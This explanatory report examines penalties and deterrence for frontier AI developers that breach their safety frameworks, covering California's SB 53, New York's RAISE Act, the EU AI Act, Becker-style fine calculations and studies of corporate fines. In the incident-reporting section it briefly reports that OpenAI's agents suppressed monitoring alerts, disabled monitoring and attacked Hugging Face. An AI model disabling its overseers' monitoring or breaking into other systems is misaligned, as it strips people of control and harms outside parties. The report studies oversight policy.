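# Penalties and deterrence for AI developers who break their safety commitments

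## Safety commitments and who can punish a breach

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They make public promises about safe development, called safety commitments, in joint pledges, statements to governments and, at greatest length, safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published document that sets out which dangers a developer tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. Before 2026, a developer that broke such a promise risked little more than bad press. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, large developers can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The penalties may not change developers' conduct, because keeping a safety promise can mean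 holding back a product while rivals release theirs.

### What a safety framework contains

Under most frameworks, a developer commits to putting certain protections in place before it releases a model with a given dangerous capability. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one such threshold at models that could significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Models at this threshold needed safeguards called ASL-3, which included automatic filters that monitor conversations in real time and block help with such weapons. ASL-3 also required tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. In May 2025 Anthropic released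 Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because its staff could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

"Significantly help" can't be measured directly. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and interprets the results, so an outsider who suspects a breach usually has to dispute the developer's judgement.

California's legislature left that arrangement in place. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including the developer's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from models it uses only in-house. But a developer need only describe how it "approaches" each subject. The act defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious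 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it doesn't set how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to hold it back.

### From voluntary promises to legal duties

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced promises from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies agreed, among other things, to let independent experts test their systems before release. The pledge had no specific deadlines or reporting requirements, according to a press report from that week, which Voonze reposted as *OpenAI, Google and other companies sign White House pledge over AI risks*.

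The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more exact. At a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. The companies also promised to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This last promise is strong, but the document set no penalty for breaking it.

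California's SB 53 makes it illegal for large AI developers to break their own safety frameworks. In the bill's findings, legislators acknowledged that major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier version by the same senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

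New York took longer to settle its law, the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, Governor Hochul signed it that December, and she signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds, but other parts of the law are stricter than California's. For example, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

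The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. Companies may sign a code of practice, which calls for a safety framework, to help show that they comply (Meta declined). The EU can therefore punish a developer for breaching the Act, but only indirectly for breaking its own promise. A developer that signs the code and then ignores its framework does, however, lose its simplest proof of compliance.

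### The four breaches under SB 53

SB 53 ties punishment to a developer's own promises more directly than the European rules do. Its penalty clause, reproduced in full in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers four kinds of breach and sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

The clearest breach is a failure to publish or send a required document. Besides the framework, a large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. In March 2025, before any such law applied, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental release and published the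 model card some weeks later. A large developer that did this now would risk a penalty. Its lawyers might argue that the release was only experimental, because under SB 53 a developer does not "deploy" a model when it gives outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

A developer can also lie in a transparency report that it publishes on time. For example, a company might claim that it ran every test its framework prescribes when its staff had skipped the biological tests to meet a launch date. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so proving that a statement was wrong may not be enough to establish a violation.

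The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Under SB 53 a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

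Only the item on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A developer would be in breach if it discovered similar behavior that materially raised catastrophic risk and did not tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But an AI system's break-in at another company may not be reportable if nobody is hurt and the damage is modest. To be reportable, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face would probably have to qualify as deception of OpenAI itself.

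SB 53 also makes it a violation for a developer to fail to follow its own framework, and this is the breach that most distinguishes the law. Suppose a company has a weapons rule like Anthropic's, and it releases a new model without the filters after its tests show that the model has reached the threshold. Under the Seoul commitments the company would only have broken a promise, but in California it has violated the law even if no one ever misuses the model.

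This is also the easiest breach for a developer to avoid, because a company that wants to drop a safeguard can change its own rule first. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Since the state punishes departures from whatever the company wrote, a developer with strict and specific rules has more ways to break the law than one with vague rules. This gives developers an incentive to cut commitments from their frameworks or make them vaguer, and a higher fine would strengthen it, though it is hard to predict how many will do so.

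Frontier developers below the $500 million line must also publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

### Who can act, and against what

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports, including from members of the public, but a customer or competitor who spots a breach cannot sue the developer for the fine. Enforcement in New York also rests with the attorney general, who announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a new office within the Department of Financial Services will run registration and filings.

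In the EU, the European Commission can punish a breach through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, fine the provider. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a power SB 53 does not provide.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI safety statute to enforce, but it polices deceptive business practices. An FTC official told reporters in 2023, in the article that Voonze reposted, that breaking a public commitment may be a deceptive practice. This authority also covers promises that appear in no safety framework. It works best against precise promises, though, and the reporters pointed out that the broad wording of the 2023 pledge could make it hard to hold anyone to it.

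The Justice Department's role is less clear. On 5 November 2026 it announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force focuses mainly on misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, and it absorbs an earlier group from January 2026. That group stems from a December 2025 executive order that directed the department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*. So the department might one day pursue a developer, but it may first ask courts to strike down the laws a state would use to do the same.

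Courts make the final decision in all of these cases, and judges can order remedies beyond fines. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, partly under the old law of public nuisance. The state is asking the court to order changes to the company's practices and to make it give up its profits from them.

None of these authorities can directly enforce the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the wording. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports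 that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month, and to "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses those dates faces no fine, but the accord could gain some legal force indirectly. If a large developer claims to have an external auditor checking its safeguards and has none, it has probably made a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. If it writes the audit into its safety framework, it has to comply with that too. This gives companies that want the accord to stay voluntary a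 reason to leave the audit out of their frameworks.

### Deterrence

A penalty deters a company when fear of punishment makes it follow a rule it would otherwise have broken. A developer may instead follow its framework out of conviction or because large customers insist on it, and then the penalty has had no effect.

Lawyers and criminologists distinguish specific deterrence from general deterrence. Specific deterrence is the effect on the company that the state punishes: a developer fined for filing an incident report late files the next one on time. General deterrence is the effect on other companies, which see the punishment and review their own procedures. Years of court supervision might reform one developer without deterring competitors who think nobody will notice their breaches. A fine too small to matter in a company's accounts might even do harm, by showing other developers how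 little a breach costs. Frontier AI is an unusual setting for general deterrence because there are perhaps a dozen companies to deter. There will be few rulings, though the companies' lawyers will read every one.

A penalty's effect on either audience depends first on its size relative to what the company gains from the breach. It also depends on certainty, the chance that someone detects, pursues and proves the breach and secures a punishment. Escalation means a higher penalty, or closer inspection, for a developer that has violated before.

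## Calculating a fine that deters

Economists usually use Gary Becker's model from *Crime and Punishment* (1968) to judge whether a fine is large enough. The model treats breaking the law like any other choice, so a person commits an offense if he expects to do better from it than from other uses of his time and money. Offenders can have the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts by breaking the law.

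For a company, the model needs four quantities. The gain from the breach is g, and the probability of sanction, which measures the certainty of punishment, is p. If the state punishes the breach, the company pays a fine, F. It may also suffer a reputational loss, L, which is the fall in its value after the breach becomes known, beyond fines, damages and legal costs. Becker used a single term for the money value of the whole punishment, but with companies it helps to separate the fine from the reputational loss because lawmakers set only the fine.

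A company that breaks the rule keeps the whole gain with probability 1 − p. With probability p it ends up with g − F − L. On average it makes g − p(F + L), so a company that cares only about its average result will comply when

p(F + L) > g

Dividing both sides by p and subtracting L gives the fine that lawmakers need:

F > g/p − L

Economists call a company "risk-neutral" if it cares only about the average outcome. Doubling the punishment deters such a company exactly as much as doubling the probability of being punished. In Becker's model, a company that dislikes risk responds more to the size of the punishment, and one that likes risk responds more to the probability.

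### A worked example

Suppose a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year can release a model a month earlier, and gain $100 million, by skipping a test that its safety framework requires. The probability of sanction is one in four, and customers and investors don't care about the breach, so L is zero. The fine then has to exceed $100 million divided by 0.25, or $400 million. If the fine were $300 million, the developer would expect to pay $75 million for a gain of $100 million, and it would skip the test.

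A fine of $400 million is 1% of this developer's annual revenue. The fine needed for deterrence varies a good deal with p and L, as the table shows. All the figures are invented.

| Probability of sanction | Fine needed if L = 0 | Fine needed if L = $100 million | Fine needed if L = $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 million | $100 million | none |
| 25% | $400 million | $300 million | $100 million |
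| 10% | $1 billion | $900 million | $700 million |
| 5% | $2 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.7 billion |

In every row, each dollar of reputational loss reduces the necessary fine by a dollar. The probability matters most when it is already low. A fall from 50% to 25% adds $200 million to the necessary fine, while a fall from 10% to 5% adds $1 billion. At a probability of 25% and with no reputational loss, California's ceiling of $1 million per violation would deter only breaches worth less than $250,000 to the developer. The state would have to prove more than 400 separate violations to deter the developer in this example.

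The formula assumes that the fine and the reputational loss arrive together, but a journalist or former employee may expose a breach that the state never proves. Suppose the public finds out half the time, the state punishes a quarter of the time, and the reputational loss L is $100 million. The developer then expects to lose $50 million in reputation, so the expected fine has to cover only the other $50 million. A fine above $200 million is enough, compared with the $300 million the table gives for the same L.

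### Fines based on harm

Becker asked how many offenses a society should tolerate, given that police and courts cost money, rather than what fine would stop every breach. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, sums up the answer as an "optimal amount of crime", the amount that minimizes society's total loss.

This way of thinking leads to a different fine, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008) set at h/p in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey of the field for an economics dictionary. Here h is the harm from the violation, so the expected fine is p times h/p, which equals h. A company facing this fine pays for the harm on average, so it breaks the rule only when its gain is larger than the harm. Polinsky and Shavell consider this ideal because their measure of social welfare counts the violator's gain as well as the victim's loss.

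Suppose that skipping the test adds one chance in 10,000 of an accident that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million and the harm-based fine is $40 million. The developer skips the test, pays an average of $10 million in fines and comes out $90 million ahead, as does society on the economists' measure. If the added chance is one in 100, the expected harm is $1 billion and the fine is $4 billion, ten times what it takes to deter the developer.

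So the two fines lead to different conduct only when the gain from a breach exceeds the harm. If the harm is always larger, a harm-based fine also stops every breach, which is the best outcome under Becker's analysis if enforcement costs nothing. A harm-based fine is the right choice when some breaches do more good than harm and the state can measure the harm. A fine above g/p suits a rule that the state wants everyone to follow.

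Safety commitments look more like the second kind of rule, partly because a developer's gain can be much larger than society's. Suppose $80 million of the $100 million is profit that rivals would otherwise have made, so society gains only $20 million from the early release. If the expected harm is $50 million, the harm-based fine is $200 million, and the developer goes ahead even though everyone else loses more than the developer gains. Becker makes a related point about theft, where much of the thief's gain is the victim's loss. Lawmakers could fix the problem by counting the rivals' lost profits as harm, which would raise the fine to $520 million, but a court would then have to estimate those profits too.

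The other reason is that a developer in California can lawfully rewrite its framework if it thinks a test is not worth a month's delay, so the fine doesn't need to be low enough to let the developer break a bad rule.

Regulators can impose a harm-based fine before an accident happens. Polinsky and Shavell compare punishing a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with punishing it only after the tank bursts. The fine for the dangerous act can be much smaller because it only has to match the expected harm, which helps when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. In the one-in-100 case above, a fine for skipping the test would be $4 billion, while a fine after the accident would be at least $100 billion, or two and a half years of the developer's revenue. California's law punishes the dangerous act. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the expected harm, and nobody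 can reliably tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

### Mistakes in measuring the gain

Courts also make mistakes about the gain, and those can be worse than mistakes about the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, give the example of a person who makes $1,000 from a harmful act. If the court estimates his gain at $950 and takes only that, he keeps $50, so he commits the act whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the court charged him for the harm instead, even a large error would probably leave the charge far above $1,000.

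A numerical example shows how much errors in measuring gain and harm matter. It involved one million people, whose gains and harms varied independently between $1 and $100. With perfect measurement, total welfare was $16.665 million. When the courts' estimates of gain and harm could each be off by up to $1, welfare fell by 32% if violators paid a fine equal to their estimated gain, and by less than 1% if they paid for the estimated harm. When the estimate of harm could be off by up to $25, welfare still fell by only 4% if they paid for the harm.

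This is a strong argument against a fine that only equals the gain. It is weaker against a fine with a safety margin, which Polinsky and Shavell suggest as a possible improvement. If the example developer's gain might be as high as $150 million, lawmakers could set the fine above $600 million. The case for harm-based penalties also depends on estimates of harm being accurate enough. An error of $25 on a scale of $100 is small compared with the difference between one chance in 100 and one in 10,000. Revenue forecasts are hard to get right, but a regulator can demand to see them. For breaches that lawmakers want to prevent altogether, the estimated gain plus a generous margin seems the better starting point for the fine.

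The same paper shows why taking away profits is rarely enough. If an act earns $100 and courts take it back only half the time, the violator still expects to keep $50. The example developer, with a one-in-four chance of losing its $100 million, would keep $75 million on average. California's demand that OpenAI give up its profits could therefore deter other developers only if they were sure they would face the same demand or expected other losses as well.

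### When a fine is too high

Lawmakers have several reasons not to respond to these uncertainties by simply setting an enormous fine for AI developers, although Becker's model seems to support doing so. In that model, inspectors cost money while a fine only transfers it, so the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily.

Courts sometimes punish the innocent, and a developer that followed its framework honestly might still lose an argument over whether its model can "significantly help" someone build a weapon. Suppose a developer that complies still has a 5% chance of being fined. Skipping the test raises that chance by 20 percentage points, to 25%, so the fine has to exceed $500 million instead of $400 million to deter it. A fine of that size would cost an honest developer an average of $25 million per release.

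Polinsky and Shavell's survey describes two responses to such a risk. Some companies take excessive precautions, which here might mean repeating tests that are no longer informative. Others do less of a useful activity, so a developer might hold back a model that would do much good and little harm. A higher fine makes both responses more attractive, just as it encourages vaguer frameworks. Clear rules and competent investigators reduce the problem without requiring a lower fine.

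Very high fines can also be harder to enforce. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe. English law once prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out. If lawmakers double the fine and judges become half as likely to impose it, the expected penalty stays the same.

A developer that has broken one rule may then face a choice about whether to commit a worse violation. Polinsky and Shavell mention a kidnapper deciding whether to kill his victim. If kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, the law gives him no further reason to spare the victim. Economists call the effect of punishing the worse act more severely "marginal deterrence."

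Lying about a skipped safety test might be worse than skipping it. Suppose the fine for skipping the test is $500 million and the probability of sanction is 25%, so a developer that skips it expects to pay $125 million. If the developer then publishes a report claiming that it ran the test, the probability drops to 10% and the expected fine to $50 million. Without a separate penalty for the false report, lying saves the developer $75 million. The fine for the false report would have to exceed $750 million to make lying cost more than it saves, because the state would collect both fines only 10% of the time.

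If lawmakers have already set the fine for skipping a test at the highest amount they will accept, they cannot add a further fine for lying about it. They could lower the first fine, but Polinsky and Shavell warn that penalties for lesser violations may then become too low to deter anyone. It may be better to catch more lies, for instance by having more investigators check developers' published reports against their test records.

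### Time ahead of rivals

Skipping a test saves a frontier developer some staff time and computing, but releasing the model earlier is usually worth much more. The developer can charge a high price for a new model only until rivals match it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects a capability that is expensive today to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If rivals need six months to catch up, a developer that spends one extra month on tests gives up a sixth of its lead.

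The value of that month is hard to estimate. The example developer takes in about $3.3 billion a month, so its $100 million gain is only 3% of one month's revenue. If the new model instead added 10% to revenue and cost almost nothing to run, the gain would be about $330 million and the necessary fine about $1.3 billion. The month is worth more if customers who arrive early stay for years, and very little if a rival releases something better the following week. A court has to guess what sales would have been if the developer had waited.

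Deterrence depends on what the company expected to gain when it made the decision, which is hard to estimate. Internal forecasts are the best evidence, but a developer that knows prosecutors will read them may stop writing them down. Some of the gain also never appears in sales, as when a company uses an untested model in-house to speed up work on the next one. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying fines that are far too low than for setting the right one. A $1 million ceiling is too low on any plausible estimate of what a month's lead is worth, but nobody could show that $400 million is enough and $350 million is not.

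The gain from skipping a test also depends on what rivals do. A developer gets a month's lead if its rivals run their tests, but if they have already skipped theirs, it skips its own to avoid falling behind. This can be a stronger motive than gaining a lead, because a developer that falls behind may lose existing customers, who may not come back. A rival whose framework never promised the test can create this pressure by releasing early, without breaking any rules.

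Widespread corner-cutting also lowers p, because investigators have more cases than they can handle, and L, because customers who dislike the breach have no cleaner supplier to go to. Suppose that when rivals comply, the example developer's gain is $100 million, p is 25% and L is $100 million. Any fine above $300 million deters it. If rivals cut corners and the gain rises to $150 million while p falls to 20% and L to zero, the fine has to exceed $750 million.

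A fine of $500 million would thus be enough to keep developers complying if they all complied already, but not to reform an industry in which everyone cheated. This is a reason to enforce the rules early, before developers come to expect breaches from one another. Sanctioning one company can also help deter the rest, apart from any fear it inspires, because they no longer have to keep up with a rival that skips its tests.

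### Do developers calculate?

Executives are unlikely to calculate p(F + L) before a launch. Becker didn't think this mattered much, and he denied that his approach assumed "perfect knowledge" or "lightning-fast calculation". The model only requires that companies break rules less often when breaches become less profitable. Still, a developer may depart from the model in ways that change the size of the fine needed to deter it or make the fine less effective.

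The easiest departure to handle is over-optimism. Polinsky and Shavell point out that behavior depends on the perceived probability of a sanction, which may be quite different from the true one. If the example developer's managers believe they have a 10% chance of a sanction when the real chance is 25%, the fine has to exceed $1 billion. Polinsky and Shavell add that people may take time to notice when enforcement improves. These laws are so new that managers have almost no past cases to learn from, and those who are convinced their model is safe may find it hard to imagine a court disagreeing. Managers could also overestimate the risk, in which case a smaller fine would do. Publicity for each successful case should correct both errors faster in an industry of a dozen companies than among millions of motorists.

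Divided responsibility is a bigger problem for this model of deterrence, because a company can break a commitment without anyone deciding to. For example, the testing team thinks the security team ran a test, the security team thinks the test was moved to the next release, and the product team launches on schedule. No one compared the gain with the fine, so a higher fine could not have changed anyone's mind that day.

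The threat of a fine might lead a company to change its procedures before an accidental breach happens. Suppose one release in ten would include an accidental breach, the fine is $400 million, and the chance of being sanctioned for a breach is 25%. The expected penalty is $10 million per release, and the company should be willing to pay up to that much for controls that prevent such accidents. Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to respond to fines by monitoring their employees and adjusting their incentives. But thorough monitoring also creates records that prosecutors can use. If the law punishes the company just as hard for a breach it found itself, a higher fine may lead it to monitor less closely.

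Other managers do choose deliberately, but in their own interest. Suppose a manager earns a $2 million bonus for launching on time and would lose $5 million in shares if the state punished the company. At a 25% probability of punishment, she expects to lose $1.25 million, less than her bonus, so she skips the test even if the company faces a $1 billion fine. A large fine gives the company good reason to put more of her pay at risk, but the company can take away only money, and no manager has a billion dollars of pay to lose. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that where employees can do more harm than they could pay for, a threat of prison may be worthwhile even if the company can afford the fine.

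A company's leaders may also want things other than profit. A founder who believes his company must build the most powerful AI first, for the good of the world or for his own place in history, will value a month's lead beyond the revenue it brings. Even a fine several times the company's profit from the breach might not deter him.

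## What studies find about the size of corporate fines

Most research on whether punishment deters companies concerns pollution and financial crime. It contains little direct evidence that larger fines deter more than smaller ones. The evidence is stronger that companies break fewer rules after a regulator fines one of them, and that investors sometimes punish a company far more heavily than regulators do.

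### Two reviews of the research

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) carried out the first systematic review of how laws, punishments and inspections affect corporate crime. They searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies. Many of these lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect, so most of the review's averages draw on fewer than ten studies.

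Some studies compared two groups, such as companies that were and weren't subject to a certain law. The reviewers expressed the difference in offending in standard deviations, a measure of how much companies vary. Other studies related an amount, such as the number of inspections, to the amount of offending, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1. The table shows the averages for companies from studies that looked at a single point in time. A positive number means less offending.

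| Measure | Type of study | Number of studies | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Group comparison | 5 | 0.02 | Narrowly not |
| Punishment | Group comparison | 5 | 0.20 | No |
| Punishment | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy | Group comparison | 8 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | No |
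| Combined measures | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | Yes |

Simpson and colleagues calculated 25 averages, including those for individual managers and for regions. Sixteen pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and none of those four measured the effect of laws or punishment alone.

It is hard to conclude anything about the size of fines from the punishment averages. The reviewers put fines, jail sentences, guilty verdicts and the likelihood of prosecution into one category, so a survey of managers who feared prosecution could count alongside a study of fines. The margin of error is also wide. For the ten correlational studies, it runs from a slight increase in offending to a modest reduction. When the reviewers separated these studies by type of offense, punishment was associated with significantly less financial and environmental crime, but they made that comparison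 with a statistical method that produces significant results more readily.

The results for inspections contradict each other. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation may provoke some companies into defiance. A simpler explanation is that inspectors visit companies they already suspect, so inspections would be correlated with violations even if they reduce them.

Combined measures are the only category with a consistent effect, but this may be mostly because of how researchers collected the data, which would make it a weak guide for regulators. Some studies in this category merged several things into one score, such as a manager's estimates of the chances of prosecution and inspection. The correlation of 0.11 is also small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in offending.

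Two years later, four of the reviewers returned to the question in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). They used 80 results from 58 studies and again found a consistent effect only for combined measures. Inspections and other regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies in some types of study but not in others. *What Works?* recommends regular inspections with some cooperation or education, together with a mixture of other measures. These recommendations deserve some caution, because an evidence map by 3ie, an organization that assesses research on public policy, gives this review a "low" confidence rating and the earlier one by Simpson and colleagues a "high" rating.

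The underlying studies have biases in both directions. In the 2014 review, studies without statistical controls found more deterrence than studies with them, and the few experiments found less deterrence than other designs. Older studies and those based on self-reports also tended to find more. These patterns suggest the averages may be too high. But regulators punish the worst offenders most, and a study that ignores this can make an effective punishment look useless or harmful.

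### How other companies respond to a fine

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Their data were unusually good because each mill had to report its discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the researchers could see violations whether or not anyone punished them. There were 423 violations and only 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000.

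In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across all the mills in the state. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others. Shimshack and Ward argue that all the mills learned that the regulator was willing to punish. In the second year the reduction was only about 27%. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on any of the mills.

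In a simple analysis, mills that had received a formal order or notice in the past year were significantly more likely to violate their limits. The difference disappeared once Shimshack and Ward accounted for each mill's usual record and for which mills regulators chose to inspect. Many of the studies in the two reviews made no such correction.

Bad spells that would have ended without a fine probably explain little of the drop, because they seem to have lasted no more than about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. A state that starts issuing fines may also have become stricter in other ways that the mills noticed and the researchers could not measure, and this is harder to rule out.

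The study is much less informative about the effect of a fine's size. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1% larger fine reduced violations across the state by 0.11% in the following year, which implies that doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%. But they treat the absence of a fine as a fine of zero, so the estimate probably reflects the effect of imposing any fine more than the effect of imposing a larger one. With only 24 fines, it would be hard to separate the two.

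Stafford (2002), as summarized by Shimshack and Ward, found that violations of American hazardous-waste rules fell after the maximum penalty rose. She had no data on actual enforcement, so she could not tell whether companies were reacting to larger fines or only to the threat of them. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, laboratory experiments have found that people respond more to the severity of punishment than to its probability, although statistical studies of crime have found the opposite.

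### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived after the 4 p.m. closing time and a teacher had to stay with the children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers and left the other four unchanged. Parents at the six centers had to pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child they collected more than ten minutes late, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels.

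The six centers averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each before the fine and about 16 while it was in force. The researchers removed the fine after twelve weeks, and the average was about 19 in the last four weeks of the study. At the four centers without a fine, the average gradually fell from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that they can't tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't cover lateness, so parents didn't know what would happen if they came late too often, and it might have been something serious, such as losing their place. When the center announced a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst that could happen, and they still believed it after the fine was removed. The second explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's patience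 as a favor that they shouldn't abuse, but once they could pay for being late, they felt free to do it as often as they liked.

Both explanations could apply to a frontier developer. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.03% of one month's revenue for the developer in the earlier example, which earns $40 billion a year, while the day-care fine was about 0.7% of a parent's monthly bill. A company that was once unsure what the government would do if it broke its safety framework can now look up the maximum fine. An engineer who objects to skipping a test can say that the company promised to run it, but a manager can now reply that the fine is only $1 million. That reply treats the promise as an expense, and the engineer may find the argument harder to win than before the law existed.

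The comparison with Haifa has limits, because a developer that breaks its framework may still face consequences worse than the fine, such as a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI, while parents in Haifa had no reason to expect anything similar. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. A French city got a better result at its public day-care centers with a different design. Its fine for late parents rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The city explained the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, and it could exclude a child as a last resort.

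The average fine in the paper-mill study was also small, yet violations fell sharply. The results probably differed because of what people learned about the consequences of the next violation. Parents in Haifa learned that the day-care center would do no more than charge them 10 shekels. The mills were used to regulators letting most violations pass, and learned that they might now be punished, perhaps with a much larger fine. A small fine can therefore deter companies if they see it as a warning of harsher penalties. It is less likely to deter them when the law sets the next fine in advance at the same small amount.

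### Reputational loss

Researchers usually estimate reputational loss from how far a company's shares fall, relative to the market, when news of a violation appears. They subtract the fines, damages and other costs the company can expect to pay, and treat the rest as reputational loss. The rest also includes the effect of any other bad news that investors infer from the violation, so the estimates can be too high.

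The best-known large estimate comes from *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), which examined all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average when the news came out. Some of this was a correction, because the false accounts had inflated the share price. A company worth $1 billion that matched the averages would lose $380 million, of which about $93 million would be the correction, $33 million the expected legal penalties and $253 million the reputational loss. The reputational loss was over seven and a half times the legal penalties.

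These losses help explain why legal penalties that averaged only $23.5 million per company might still deter some fraud. They didn't deter the 585 companies in the study, whose managers may have expected to escape notice. Karpoff and colleagues have no reliable figure for the chance of getting caught. There were about 40% as many enforcement actions as companies that restated their accounts, but some restatements are innocent and some frauds never lead to a restatement.

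Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of an environmental violation appeared, but the loss was about the same size as their legal penalties, which left little or no reputational loss. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, according to the asset manager Mirova's document of the same title.

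Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the earlier analysis and also found no significant reputational loss on average. They found the same for more recent violations, even though the average legal penalty had risen.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

The contrast between fraud and pollution suggests that markets punish a company for harming the people it deals with. Investors misled by false accounts will demand better terms before they lend to the company or buy its shares again. People who live beside a river polluted by a paper mill may be just as angry, but if they never bought anything from the mill, they can't take their business elsewhere.

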